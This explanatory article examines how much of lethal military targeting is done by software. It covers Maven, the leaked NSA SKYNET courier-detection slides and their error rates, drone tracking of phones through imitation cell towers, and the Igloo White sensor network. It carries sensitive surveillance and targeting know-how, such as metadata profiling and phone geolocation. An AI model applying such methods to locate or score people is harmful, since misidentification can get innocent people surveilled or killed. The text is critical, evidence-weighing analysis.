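# How much of a lethal targeting decision is computerised: sensors, data mining and opaque software in military intelligence

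## What happens between a sensor reading and a strike?

Targeting is how an armed force picks people, places and equipment to attack, ranks them and chooses a weapon for each. Most of the information comes from sensors, in the form of intercepted radio and telephone traffic, satellite images, drone video and radar returns. Someone eventually decides whether to fire, and after a strike someone assesses the damage. For most of the twentieth century, people did almost all the reading, comparing and list-keeping between the sensor reading and the decision to fire. Programs now mark vehicles in video, merge reports from different sensors on one map and suggest which aircraft should attack which target. US forces used their main platform for this, the Maven Smart System, in the 2026 war with Iran.

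A strike involves many decisions, so it is hard to say how much of the decision to kill has passed to software overall. It is easier to judge this for each of nine steps: collecting data, detecting, identifying, locating and tracking, nominating and ranking, vetting, matching a weapon, approving and releasing, and assessing the result.

### Nine steps and one suspected launcher

In an invented case, an army fears its enemy's mobile ballistic missiles. A long vehicle is parked under trees beside a road in a valley. It may be a missile launcher, or a timber lorry whose driver stopped there for shade.

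First, sensors collect the data. A radar satellite scans the ground, a drone films a road, and a listening post records radio traffic nearby. Crews once worked such sensors by hand and carried the film or transcript to an analyst. Commanders still set the priorities, but many sensors now record around the clock, and networks deliver the results almost at once. They produce far more material than analysts can review. Some drone footage went unwatched during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

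Detection means noticing that something is there. Analysts did this by watching the screen, but they could never keep up. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite-imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures. Software can scan the frames instead and draw a box around anything that resembles what its developers trained it to find. It draws one around the long shape under the trees. If it hadn't, perhaps no person would ever have looked at that patch of forest, so software can make a decision at this stage that nobody later approves.

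An analyst would identify the vehicle by comparing its length, axles and shadow with reference photographs and asking what a launcher would be doing in that valley. Software does a narrower job with a classifier, a program that assigns a person or object to a category, here "launcher" or "not a launcher". The classifier usually produces a score, a number for how strongly the input resembles the category, and flags the object if the score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. Lowering the threshold flags more launchers but also more lorries. The false-positive rate is the share of non-launchers that the program flags, and the miss rate is the share of launchers that it fails to flag. An officer looking at a flag most needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged objects that really are launchers. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a launcher only if somebody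 has tested the program on vehicles whose identity was known and found that about 90 per cent of those scoring 0.9 were launchers.

When a strike needs a precise aimpoint, a box on a screen is not enough, and certified analysts measure the target's position in three dimensions. They follow the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US armed forces' manual on targeting. If the vehicle drives off, somebody has to follow it from one camera to the next, though tracking software can now do much of this work. Data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors or databases into one picture, can link the radio burst to the vehicle in the video. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, as saying that before such tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. The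 complaint is plausible, but the figures are the recollection of the man who built the remedy, and nobody has published a measurement to compare them with. Fusion can also go wrong in a way that a single sensor cannot. If the radio belonged to a farmer in the next field, the merged picture would be wrong but would look better supported than any of the separate reports.

Next, somebody proposes the vehicle as a target. US targeting staff open an electronic folder for it, with its identity, its function, pictures and legal notes, and add it to a list of candidates. A day's draft list may hold more targets than the available aircraft can attack, so the staff mark a cut line. People once did all of this on paper and through argument, but software can now fill in much of the folder and order the list. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026)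 describes software agents, programs that carry out a chain of tasks by themselves, which are meant to produce the options as well.

Vetting is optional in the 2018 manual. The commander asks the intelligence agencies to vet targets that carry a high risk of mistaken description or that may also serve civilians, but their answers do not restrict the commander's authority to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff explain that if the agencies vetted every target, they would have less time for the risky ones. A separate check, validation, does apply, and it tests whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war (which obliges attackers to verify what they attack) and the rules of engagement. For the vehicle in the valley, a person would ask whether anyone has reason to think it is a lorry, and what is nearby. Software can instantly compare the coordinates with a no-strike list of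 places such as hospitals and schools, but it cannot find a school that nobody put on the list. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) brought to public notice a Pentagon manual on target development, which includes a warning in bold type that carelessness at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions".

Computers have matched weapons to targets for much longer than they have recognised vehicles. Staff enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the height and range of release and the angle at which the bomb falls, and a model estimates the likely damage and the number of weapons needed. The model uses munitions data and physics, and a specialist can rerun the calculation. Staff also estimate the harm to civilians, but under the manual a casualty estimate alone must not decide whether the strike is authorised. Newer software also helps users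 choose which aircraft or other weapon to send. In Pentagon demonstrations that CSIS describes, a user compares the nearby options by time to strike, distance and fuel.

In every official US account, people still approve strikes and release weapons. An officer with the authority gives the order, someone transmits it, and a crew fires. Software carries the order, and in the same demonstrations the user can send it from the screen that showed the box.

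After the strike, analysts compare pictures from before and after, estimate the damage and may recommend a second attack. Software can help with the comparison, and by 2018 it was already feeding assessment reports into the target databases. This is also the last chance to discover that the supposed launcher was a lorry, but burnt-out vehicles can look much alike from above. If nobody discovers the error at this stage, the people who set the threshold never learn of it.

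### The official cycle

The Pentagon's Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work differently, into six phases: a commander states objectives and guidance; staff develop and prioritise targets; they analyse which weapons or other means would work; the commander approves a list and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the missions; and analysts assess the results. The phases may overlap or run out of order. Identification, nomination and vetting mostly fall in the second phase, and approval of planned targets in the fourth. The first phase has no counterpart among the nine steps, but it matters because the commander uses it to say what kinds of thing are worth attacking.

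The cycle covers both deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting deals with targets planners already know about, such as a bridge or a headquarters, and leaves time for folders and review boards. Dynamic targeting deals mainly with targets that turn up during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. (An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* introduced these names to replace "planned" and "immediate" targeting.) Dynamic targeting has its own short sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. "Fix" means confirming what the thing is and exactly where it is. Italy's reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine places positive identification at this step, in a version of the sequence that also includes "exploit".

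On paper, the same general standards of care apply to deliberate and dynamic targeting. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before they attack it, and that a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may complete the whole sequence with much shorter coordination.

The suspected launcher is a time-sensitive target, which means the joint force commander has validated it as so dangerous, or so valuable and fleeting, that the force will divert sensors and weapons from other work to attack it. Mobile ballistic missiles are the manual's example, since planners normally know that they exist but not where they are. To save time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to coordinate and decide as much as possible in advance.

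That advice changes what the later approval involves. If the commander decided three weeks ago that launchers of this type are to be attacked wherever they appear, the officer on shift still has to check the surroundings and the rules of engagement, but need not reconsider whether a launcher is worth attacking. The main remaining question is whether this vehicle is a launcher, which the classifier has already scored. The more a force decides beforehand, the more the final approval depends on identification, which is one of the steps where software now does the most.

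### What "a human decides" covers

A decision-support system is software that proposes, ranks or describes options while a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the valley, a decision-support system shows an officer the box, the label and a choice of aircraft, and nothing happens until the officer acts. With an autonomous weapon, somebody launches a munition into the valley programmed to hit launchers, and the munition selects its target using its own classifier, which could be the same program that the decision-support system uses.

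US commanders rely heavily on the difference between supporting the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) and controlling it, a distinction one of them drew in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. An appendix to the 2018 manual likewise classes targeting automation as decision support and tells staff not to rely on it in place of expertise. It gives the example of a system that pulls in weather data automatically. The system may give the data to people who do not know its weaknesses, or whether any forecaster has looked at it, and they may then make a risky decision based on out-of-date information.

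The claim that "a human decides" can be true of the approval step even when software has done most of the detecting, labelling, tracking and ranking that led up to it. The officer can reject the launcher as a target, but cannot easily notice a vehicle the software did not mark with a box, or see that a label rests on a score just over the threshold, unless the screen is designed to show it. A program that picks one vehicle out of ten thousand and puts it at the top of a list has done some selecting in the ordinary sense of the word. A Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets" may have meant something else by "select".

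The official definition of autonomy in weapons is unsettled. The Pentagon's policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023), written by the leader of the group that drafted the original, explains the first major update, which took effect in January 2023. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. The title of *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) suggests that the argument about terms has continued since the update. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another revision within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes, more radically, treating the software kill chain as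 a weapon system in its own right. The weapons policy covers a missile with a small onboard classifier but may not cover a network that finds and ranks a thousand targets. The proposal would close that gap, but it would also make it harder to decide where the weapon ends, because the chain includes inputs such as weather feeds.

The doctrine is changing too. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting manual without publishing it. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a new chapter whose writers foresee "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and describe humans as initiating them today. This doesn't contradict the official's assurance, which concerns the present, because the chapter describes a future that its writers think speed may force on them. But a human who only monitors has to step in to prevent a strike,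 so it goes ahead if that person is busy or slow.

### How far to trust the evidence

Most of this work is secret, and what the public knows comes from people with something at stake.

Published doctrine is authentic and good evidence of what commanders expect their staffs to do, but much weaker evidence of what a tired shift did on a given night. It also goes out of date. The Pentagon revised the manual in 2024 and again in 2026, but Bloomberg found no edition later than 2018 available to the public. ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the services' detailed handbook for fleeting targets, is entirely restricted.

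Officials tend to report the number of strikes during a war. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran in under a week, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. ABC17 News reported that Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told an audience that his command had built a system able to handle over a thousand targets a day. Both claims may well be accurate, but they don't show how many of the targets were correctly identified.

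Company demonstrations are even weaker evidence, but they show what a screen looks like and what the seller thinks a customer wants. Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, published one in 2023 that showed an invented scenario with planned features, according to a CSIS explainer. The explainer also draws on company papers that outsiders cannot read.

Leaked documents are useful because nobody wrote them for the public. A leaked slide can prove that an agency built or tested a method, but seldom that anyone died because of it, and its author may have exaggerated to impress a superior. Anonymous officers may be the only witnesses to how a system worked in practice. Their accounts deserve most weight when several officers independently describe the same detail or a document confirms it. An unsupported number from one unnamed person deserves much less. For instance, an anonymous official at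 the US agency for satellite and map intelligence told the journalist Katrina Manson that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. We don't know what the official timed, or whether checking also got faster, so we can do little with the claim except attribute it.

Official auditors and investigators usually produce the best reports because they can demand records and have no product to sell, but they answer only the questions in their remit. In April 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's wider effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons. CSIS's list of the faults in that effort, drawn from the report, consists of missing goals, duplicated work and restrictive data rules, and includes no error rate.

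## How do phone records become a list of suspects?

A camera can record the distinctive shape of a missile launcher, but a man who carries messages for al-Qaeda looks like anyone else, so an agency has to identify him by his behaviour. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to find such couriers by how they used their mobile phones. Its analysts described the attempt in *SKYNET* (2012), a set of slides dated 5 June and subtitled "Courier Detection via Machine Learning". Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides, and The Intercept first published them in *SKYNET* (2015).

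The analysts reported their own error rates, which intelligence agencies almost never do in public. They were also showing colleagues a method they hoped would work, and they called the results preliminary.

### Searching for a way of using a phone

The process starts with metadata, which is data about a communication (who, when, where, which device) rather than its content. When a phone makes a call, the network records which cell tower handled it, so a month of call records also shows roughly where the phone has been. In a companion slide deck, published by The Intercept on the same day, the NSA reports acquiring such records in bulk from Pakistan's major phone companies. The deck does not show whether the companies knew.

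The SKYNET analysts began with a handful of selectors that they believed belonged to couriers. A selector is an identifier, such as a phone or SIM number, that an agency uses to search or track. The analysts scanned every selector that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million of them, for other people who used phones in similar ways. They deliberately left out the usual method of extending a list of suspects, which is to look at whom the suspects call and then at whom those people call. A man could therefore score highly without ever having called a suspect.

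For each selector, the software calculated 80 features, which are numerical measures of how the phone was used. The slides show only a few, including the number of different cell towers the phone used and its average number of incoming voice calls a day. Couriers' phones used more towers than a typical Pakistani phone because couriers travelled more. The companion deck has a longer list of behaviour that interested the NSA, such as light use, incoming calls only, frequent swapping of SIM cards or handsets, switching the phone off often, and overnight trips. It also includes suggested questions for analysts to answer from the data, such as who travels to or from Peshawar every other Sunday.

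These habits all have innocent explanations. A lorry driver passes many phone towers, and someone short of money may take calls but make none. The method works only if couriers combine these habits in a way that lorry drivers don't.

### Seven couriers and a random forest

The analysts had seven known courier selectors, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. They held out one selector at a time, built a detector from the other six, and checked how highly it scored the missing one. For comparison, they drew 100,000 random Pakistani selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target. That assumption does little harm, because if there were 100 couriers among 55 million selectors, a random 100,000 would contain about 0.2 couriers on average.

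Their first detector averaged the known couriers' features into one typical profile and scored other selectors by how close they were to it. It did badly. With the threshold set to catch half of the held-out couriers, it also flagged 20 per cent of ordinary selectors, or 43 per cent if it used only the features of outgoing traffic. Random guessing would have flagged 50 per cent. Results had been much better in earlier trials, until the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region and did not belong to the US or its closest intelligence partners. Some of the earlier success had probably come from telling couriers apart from foreigners and international travellers, which is much easier.

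A random forest did far better. It consists of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. In one tree, the first question might be whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month and, if it did, the next might be whether it made fewer than one call a day. (These numbers are invented.) The answers lead to a label, "courier" or "not a courier". To build a tree, a program tries many possible questions on the training examples and keeps the ones that best separate the couriers from everyone else. A single tree tends to fit its examples too closely, including their chance patterns. So the program builds each tree from a different random sample of the records and considers only a few randomly picked features for each question. The trees then make different mistakes, many of which cancel out when the trees vote. In the simplest version, a selector's score is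 the share of trees that vote "courier".

Using only outgoing traffic, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of ordinary selectors at the threshold where it missed half of the couriers. To get more examples, the analysts searched Anchory, an NSA store of intelligence reports, for reports that carried a particular office's code and the word "courier". From the phone numbers in those reports, they kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. With these selectors added to the training data, the false-positive rate fell to 0.008 per cent at the same miss rate.

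Half of seven couriers is three or four people, so even if the seven were a fair sample of all couriers, the true detection rate could be anywhere between about 10 and 90 per cent. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it rests on only eight selectors (0.008 per cent of 100,000). The analysts chose the additional examples partly because their travel looked interesting, so the forest partly learned what NSA analysts already found interesting.

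Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in remarks to the technology site Ars Technica. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that there were very few known terrorists to train and test a model on, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullsh*t". In a milder message reported in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, he called random forests a good algorithm but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation inadequate.

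Ball's first objection applies only if the analysts tested the forest on the same records they used to train it. They held out each courier before testing on him, so the miss rate is not affected. They did not record whether the 100,000 ordinary selectors in the training data were also the ones on which they counted false positives. If they were, the forest had already been trained to label those people as non-couriers, and it would wrongly flag a larger share of new people than the analysts measured. Ball's point about unrepresentative data is harder to answer. All seven couriers worked for al-Qaeda's senior leadership, perhaps on the same few routes, and a courier with different habits might score no higher than someone who is not a courier.

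### What the error rates mean for 55 million phones

Suppose both false-positive rates were exactly right. A rate of 0.18 per cent sounds tiny, but the program would apply it to almost everyone in the data:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000 false flags

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 false flags

Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of couriers in the whole population searched. Nobody outside the NSA knows it, and the agency may not have known it either. If 100 of the selectors belong to real couriers, a program with a 50 per cent miss rate flags 50 of them. The precision is then 50 ÷ (50 + 99,000), or about 0.05 per cent, at the higher false-positive rate, and 50 ÷ (50 + 4,400), or about 1.1 per cent, at the lower one. Even with the better forest, about 99 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

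The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers:

| Real couriers among 55 million selectors | Couriers flagged | Precision at 0.18% false positives | Precision at 0.008% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

If there were 100 couriers, the program could wrongly flag only about one ordinary selector in 1.1 million for half of its flags to be right. A test on 100,000 selectors could not establish a rate that low, because even if it produced no false flags, the true rate could still be much higher.

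The calculation treats each selector as one person, which is only roughly true because one person may use several SIM cards and a family may share one. This changes the number of people under suspicion, but the precision remains poor.

### A shortlist is a different use

The NSA could also sort all 55 million selectors by score and give analysts the top few hundred, instead of acting on every selector above a threshold. The analysts tested this too, by counting how many of the highest-scoring selectors were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had ordered surveillance of them.

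With the original training data, one of the top 100 selectors was tasked, and five of the top 500. After the analysts added the selectors from the courier reports, the counts rose to six and 21. Random lists of the same sizes would have contained 0.13 and 0.64 tasked selectors on average, so the analysts claimed a 46-fold improvement over chance for the top 100. This is a real gain for someone deciding which files to read first, because the top of the list can contain a much higher proportion of couriers than the whole flagged group, and the workload stays fixed regardless of population size.

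But "tasked" only means that the NSA already had an interest in the phone. A tasked selector might belong to a courier, a financier or someone the agency suspected by mistake. The 94 selectors in the top 100 that were not tasked might be new couriers or false alarms, and nobody reported following them up. The analysts may also have included selectors they had used for training in the count. Phone numbers from NSA reports about couriers are likely to be tasked, and a random forest tends to give its own training examples high scores, so including them could explain some of the rise from one to six.

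Another figure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, gives a reason for doubt. In the test on known couriers, the analysts calculated it by dividing one by each held-out courier's place in the ranking and averaging the results. It fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14 when they added the new training data, even though the false-positive rate improved. If one of seven couriers ranked second and the other six came far down the list, the result would be about 1/14, and a shortlist might include only one of the seven.

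A list sorted by score would have a top 100 even if every courier in Pakistan threw away his phone, so being on it can't by itself show that somebody is a courier. The issue of flagging and ranking arose again with Lavender, the Israeli system that scored people in Gaza.

The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE*, another set of NSA slides, shows that analysts want a ranking because initial checks still leave them with too many identifiers of "possible interest". The slides propose ranking leads by behaviour, with adjustable thresholds for what happens next. The companion SKYNET deck also includes a stage in which a "human in the loop" reads and evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. The analyst looks at who was near the same tower as a suspected courier when he arrived, whether two phones travel together and which handsets people share, then repeats the procedure with the new identifiers.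 One high score can therefore also put a courier's travelling companions under suspicion.

### The journalist near the top

On one slide, the highest scorer among phone selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore is "PROB AHMED ZAIDAN". The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and as an employee of Al Jazeera. Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan was the channel's Islamabad bureau chief, as International Business Times' *Skynet* reported when the slides came out. The slide does not support the claim in some accounts that he was the top scorer in all of Pakistan.

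He probably scored highly because a reporter covering militants travels to the places where they live and may well take precautions with his phone. The forest has no feature for the purpose of a journey. His al-Qaeda label must have come from somewhere else, since a forest trained on phone behaviour produces only a score. Privacy SOS quotes The Intercept as reporting that the US government had put him on a watch list of suspected terrorists. The analysts may therefore have seen his high score as a success, because the program had found someone whom another part of the government already suspected. If that suspicion was wrong, the match would have reinforced it.

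Zaidan still had his job in 2015, three years after the date on the slides, so his score did not automatically lead to a missile strike.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

In February 2016, Ars Technica published an article whose headline said that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, summarises Robbins's argument in three points: that the method is a normal way to sift a large dataset for candidates, that the candidates were leads for following an organisation's activity and not likely targets themselves, and that the slides present an experiment not yet in operational use.

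The slides better support Robbins's reading. They describe no strike, target folder or procedure for passing names to people who could order an attack. The program's purpose also fits his reading, because a courier is valuable to an intelligence agency mainly as someone who may lead it to the people whose messages he carries, and killing him ends the trail. The 99,000 false flags are a good reason never to use the program as a kill list, but they aren't evidence that anyone used it that way.

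None of this shows that SKYNET stayed harmless. The companion deck lists "courier machine learning models" among its working analytics, and nobody outside the agency knows what happened to the programme after 2012. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says that SKYNET is unlikely to have selected targets alone, and that tools of this kind were much more likely to be one source among several. This is plausible, but it is a guess. Even as one source, a score could contribute to a death by drawing attention to a phone, if later intelligence seemed to confirm the suspicion.

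### How a drone finds a SIM card

The evidence is much better for a different use of phone data. Once the military has a man's name and a selector it believes is his, it can use the phone to find him.

The Intercept (2014) described how drones locate a target's phone, drawing on NSA documents and an anonymous former drone operator with Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which runs secret American raids and strikes. A mobile phone regularly looks for a cell tower to connect to. The drone carries a device that imitates one, and the target's phone connects to it without the user knowing. JSOC's system was code-named GILGAMESH. Schneier's *Finding People's Locations Based on Their Activities in Cyberspace* explains that the drone can measure the signal's strength repeatedly as it flies and infer its distance from the phone each time. Each distance puts the phone somewhere on a circle around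 the drone's position, and the phone is roughly where the circles cross. The military could locate a phone to within 30 feet, or about nine metres.

The CIA had a related system, SHENANIGANS, which collected data from any wireless router, computer or phone within range of an aircraft. One of its operators wrote that a six-month mission of 43 flights had "mapped the Wi-Fi fingerprint of nearly every major town in Yemen".

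The military called this sequence "find, fix, finish". In Yemen, according to the former operator, the lock on the phone was the find, video from the air was the fix, and the strike was the finish. He estimated from the missions he knew that phone tracking triggered almost 90 per cent of the operations in Afghanistan that ended in a strike or a night raid. The Intercept's *Firing Blind* gives a firmer figure from a secret Pentagon study, in which signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) made up more than half of the intelligence on targets in Yemen and Somalia in 2012.

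The study is part of the Drone Papers, a set of secret slides from another anonymous source. According to Lawfare, the set contains two Pentagon slide decks on operations in Somalia and Yemen, one on a campaign in Afghanistan called Operation Haymaker, and a "geolocation watchlist". The watchlist links SIM card and handset codes to named people, and the drone's device depends on that link.

In these documents, the list of people to kill is short and comes from a slow, human process. The Intercept describes how analysts condensed intelligence on a suspect into a summary called a "baseball card", added operational details and sent the package up the chain of command. The president took an average of 58 days to sign off on a target, and US forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike. A slide shows 16 approved targets in Yemen and four in Somalia in June 2012. In the earlier reporting, the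 former JSOC operator had recalled 16 and five for May 2013. His figures are close to those on the slide, which was published later, and this makes the rest of his account more credible.

### Whose phone is it?

To find a suspect by locating a SIM card, the military also has to know that the card belongs to him and that he has it with him. The card's location doesn't establish either.

The first link, between a selector and a person, can be wrong from the start. The source of the Drone Papers said that analysts attributed selectors to the wrong people strikingly often, and sometimes realised only months or years later that "it was his mother's phone the whole time". A correct link can also become wrong when phones or SIM cards change hands. According to the former operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards associated with them, while others lent their phones to friends, wives or children.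 Some Taliban leaders collected everyone's SIM cards at a meeting, mixed them in a bag and handed them out again, after which even accurate tracking of the cards would identify the wrong people.

Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2012 to 2014, made the same point to The Intercept. He said someone has to check that the person is there, "because what you really intercepted was the phone".

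The video was supposed to provide that check. Analysts studied it for distinguishing physical characteristics, and a British document on targeting in Afghanistan mentions clothing and gait. This can catch an obvious mistake, such as a child carrying the phone. But the crew points the camera at the phone's location, already expecting to see the suspect. A man of about the right height is weak confirmation. Nine metres can also cover several rooms of a house or everyone in a car.

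As another safeguard, a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence. A spokesperson for the National Security Council told The Intercept in 2014 that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". The former operator did not dispute the two-source rule, but he complained that both sources often involved NSA data. A second source adds little certainty if it depends on the same mistaken link between a phone number and a name as the first.

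The video also had gaps, which the Pentagon study called "blinks". The study found that there were too few aircraft to watch Yemen and Somalia continuously, partly because they had to fly so far from their base in Djibouti. The military also received only 50 reports of cell-phone data a month in Yemen and 160 in Somalia, compared with 8,900 in Afghanistan. The study argued for more aircraft and bases, which was a reason to stress the shortages but no obvious reason to invent the counts.

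Nobody has published how often phone tracking led to the wrong person. The former operator said that it had "absolutely" killed innocent people, but also insisted that it had removed terrorists and bomb-making networks. The Intercept presented Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone sensor operator, as support for this account, but Bryant said he had no idea where the intelligence on his targets came from. He can describe the effects of the strikes and how targets changed their phones, but he is a much weaker source on the NSA's part in finding those targets.

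The Haymaker slides show that a strike on one correctly located phone could kill several people whom nobody had selected. Between January 2012 and February 2013, the campaign's airstrikes killed more than 200 people, of whom 35 were the intended targets. During one five-month period, nearly 90 per cent of the dead were not the intended targets. Many of these people were presumably near the right man when the missile hit, and some may have been fighters themselves, so the figures don't show how often the phone was wrong, though people sometimes mistake them for an error rate.

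The records can't show how many of the others were civilians. The military labelled people it killed in targeted strikes "enemy killed in action" even if they were not the targets, and according to the source the label stayed unless evidence emerged to clear them. Drones stayed overhead after a strike to check whether it had hit the target and whether the phone was gone, but a destroyed phone doesn't confirm that the target was killed.

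### Killing people without names

In a signature strike, the attackers target a person or group whose behaviour matches a pattern they associate with militants, without knowing who the targets are. SKYNET also looked for patterns of behaviour, and many writers have linked it to signature strikes.

*Deadly Algorithms*, an article in Radical Philosophy, describes signature strikes as using data analytics to work out typical "terrorist" behaviour and match it to people on the ground. Cori Crider takes a similar view in *Killer algorithms*, a Jordan Times article about a man named Faisal whose relatives died in a strike in Yemen. She argues that a person "almost certainly" fired on software's recommendation, because the US has admitted attacking people whose identities it did not know, has few human sources in Yemen and relies on signals data. The admission is important evidence about the strikes,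 but the role of software is her inference. A crew could also decide from video alone, without a classifier, that a group of armed men looked like militants.

The two articles disagree on whether the practice was still going on. *Deadly Algorithms* says it had recently ended, while Crider, writing during Donald Trump's first presidency, says that such attacks make up most drone strikes. An opinion article in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, says the Obama administration treated any "military age males" in Pakistan as legitimate targets, an even cruder criterion that would not require a random forest.

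The best-known evidence that people are killed on the basis of data is a remark by Michael Hayden, a retired general who directed both the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." The World Socialist Web Site (2016), which opposes the drone campaign, quotes it immediately after stating that an unknown share of strikes relied on programs like SKYNET. Hayden was in a position to know, and his remark confirms that metadata contributed to killings, but he didn't name a program or say at which step the metadata was used. The remark would also be true of a strike on a known man whose SIM card a drone had located, which is the use for which the leaked documents and the former operator provide evidence.

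### Which steps the software did

Software collected most of the data in these programmes. Call records flowed in bulk into NSA databases, and pods on aircraft gathered phone signals. In the SKYNET experiment, software also picked out suspects, because no team of analysts could have compared 55 million selectors on 80 features. Locating a phone was largely automatic, though people flew the drones and watched the video.

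Identification was partly automated. The random forest could score how closely a phone's behaviour resembled a courier's, but deciding whose phone it was required other records and an analyst's judgement. The "PROB" before Zaidan's name shows that the analysts were not certain. Software ranked the leads automatically, but in the documented strike process analysts prepared the nominations, officials reviewed them and the president approved them. People also released the weapons and assessed the results. The documents contain little about how anyone matched a weapon to a target.

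People decided whether to kill a named man, but the final strike depended on a machine's report of where his phone was. Someone might approve the name weeks before anyone knew who would be holding the phone at the time of the strike.

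## How do satellites, drones and ground sensors find targets?

A drone can find a phone because the phone keeps contacting cell towers, but a truck under trees sends no such signal. In the late 1960s, the US Air Force therefore planted devices beside the roads of southern Laos to detect the noise and vibration of passing trucks. The trucks were carrying North Vietnamese supplies to the war in South Vietnam along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of jungle roads and paths. The sensor system, Operation Igloo White, ran from 1968 to 1973 and was the first large attempt to use sensors to monitor a battlefield and computers to predict where the enemy would be next.

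Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam by 1966, and a group of university scientists called the Jasons proposed an electronic barrier instead. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, puts the cost of the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, plus about $200 million a year to run it.

### Wiring the Ho Chi Minh Trail

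The military planted about 20,000 sensors, most of them from aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004). The most common type was a spike about 80 centimetres long that stuck in the ground and detected vibration. Others carried microphones and hung in the trees from camouflaged parachutes. Crews dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, hoping that at least three would work, and replaced them when the batteries ran down after a few weeks.

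The sensors' radio signals were too weak to reach the computers in Thailand, so relay aircraft circled within range day and night. The Air Force tried to replace the large crewed aircraft with a small radio-controlled plane, but a pilot always sat in it in case something failed. One navigator remembered the typical pilot setting out with his blanket, "a gallon of coffee, and War and Peace". Remote control needed about 46 more people on the ground, and the Air Force gave it up in 1971.

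The signals went to Nakhon Phanom air base, where Task Force Alpha, a unit of about 400 Air Force staff, worked with two IBM 360/65 computers. The computers stored a map of the trail and the position of every sensor, so they could immediately show where something had triggered a sensor.

### From a string of sensors to a bomb

A single activation was weak evidence of a truck, because wind, rain, thunder and animals (especially frogs) also triggered the sensors. But a truck driving past a string of sensors set them off one after another, so analysts could work out its direction from the order of the activations and its speed from the time between them. In special strike zones, Task Force Alpha had three strings laid along the road, which also let analysts estimate the size of a convoy and predict where aircraft could intercept it.

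In an invented example, a convoy passes one string of sensors at 21:00 and the next, three kilometres further south, at 21:15. It is moving at 12 kilometres an hour, so it should reach a bend four kilometres further on at 21:35. Controllers passed a predicted place and time like this to fighter-bombers, which used a radio navigation system to arrive on schedule and covered the area with bomblets the size of baseballs. If the convoy slowed to eight kilometres an hour after the second string, it would be 1.3 kilometres short of the bend when the bomblets fell. An Air Force general told reporters in 1971 that the service used area weapons because it never "saw" the trucks.

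The crews often couldn't see the results either. Major General Alton Slay, the operations chief at the Seventh Air Force, the headquarters that ran the bombing, said nobody could prove "that we killed a single truck" with these night attacks on predicted positions.

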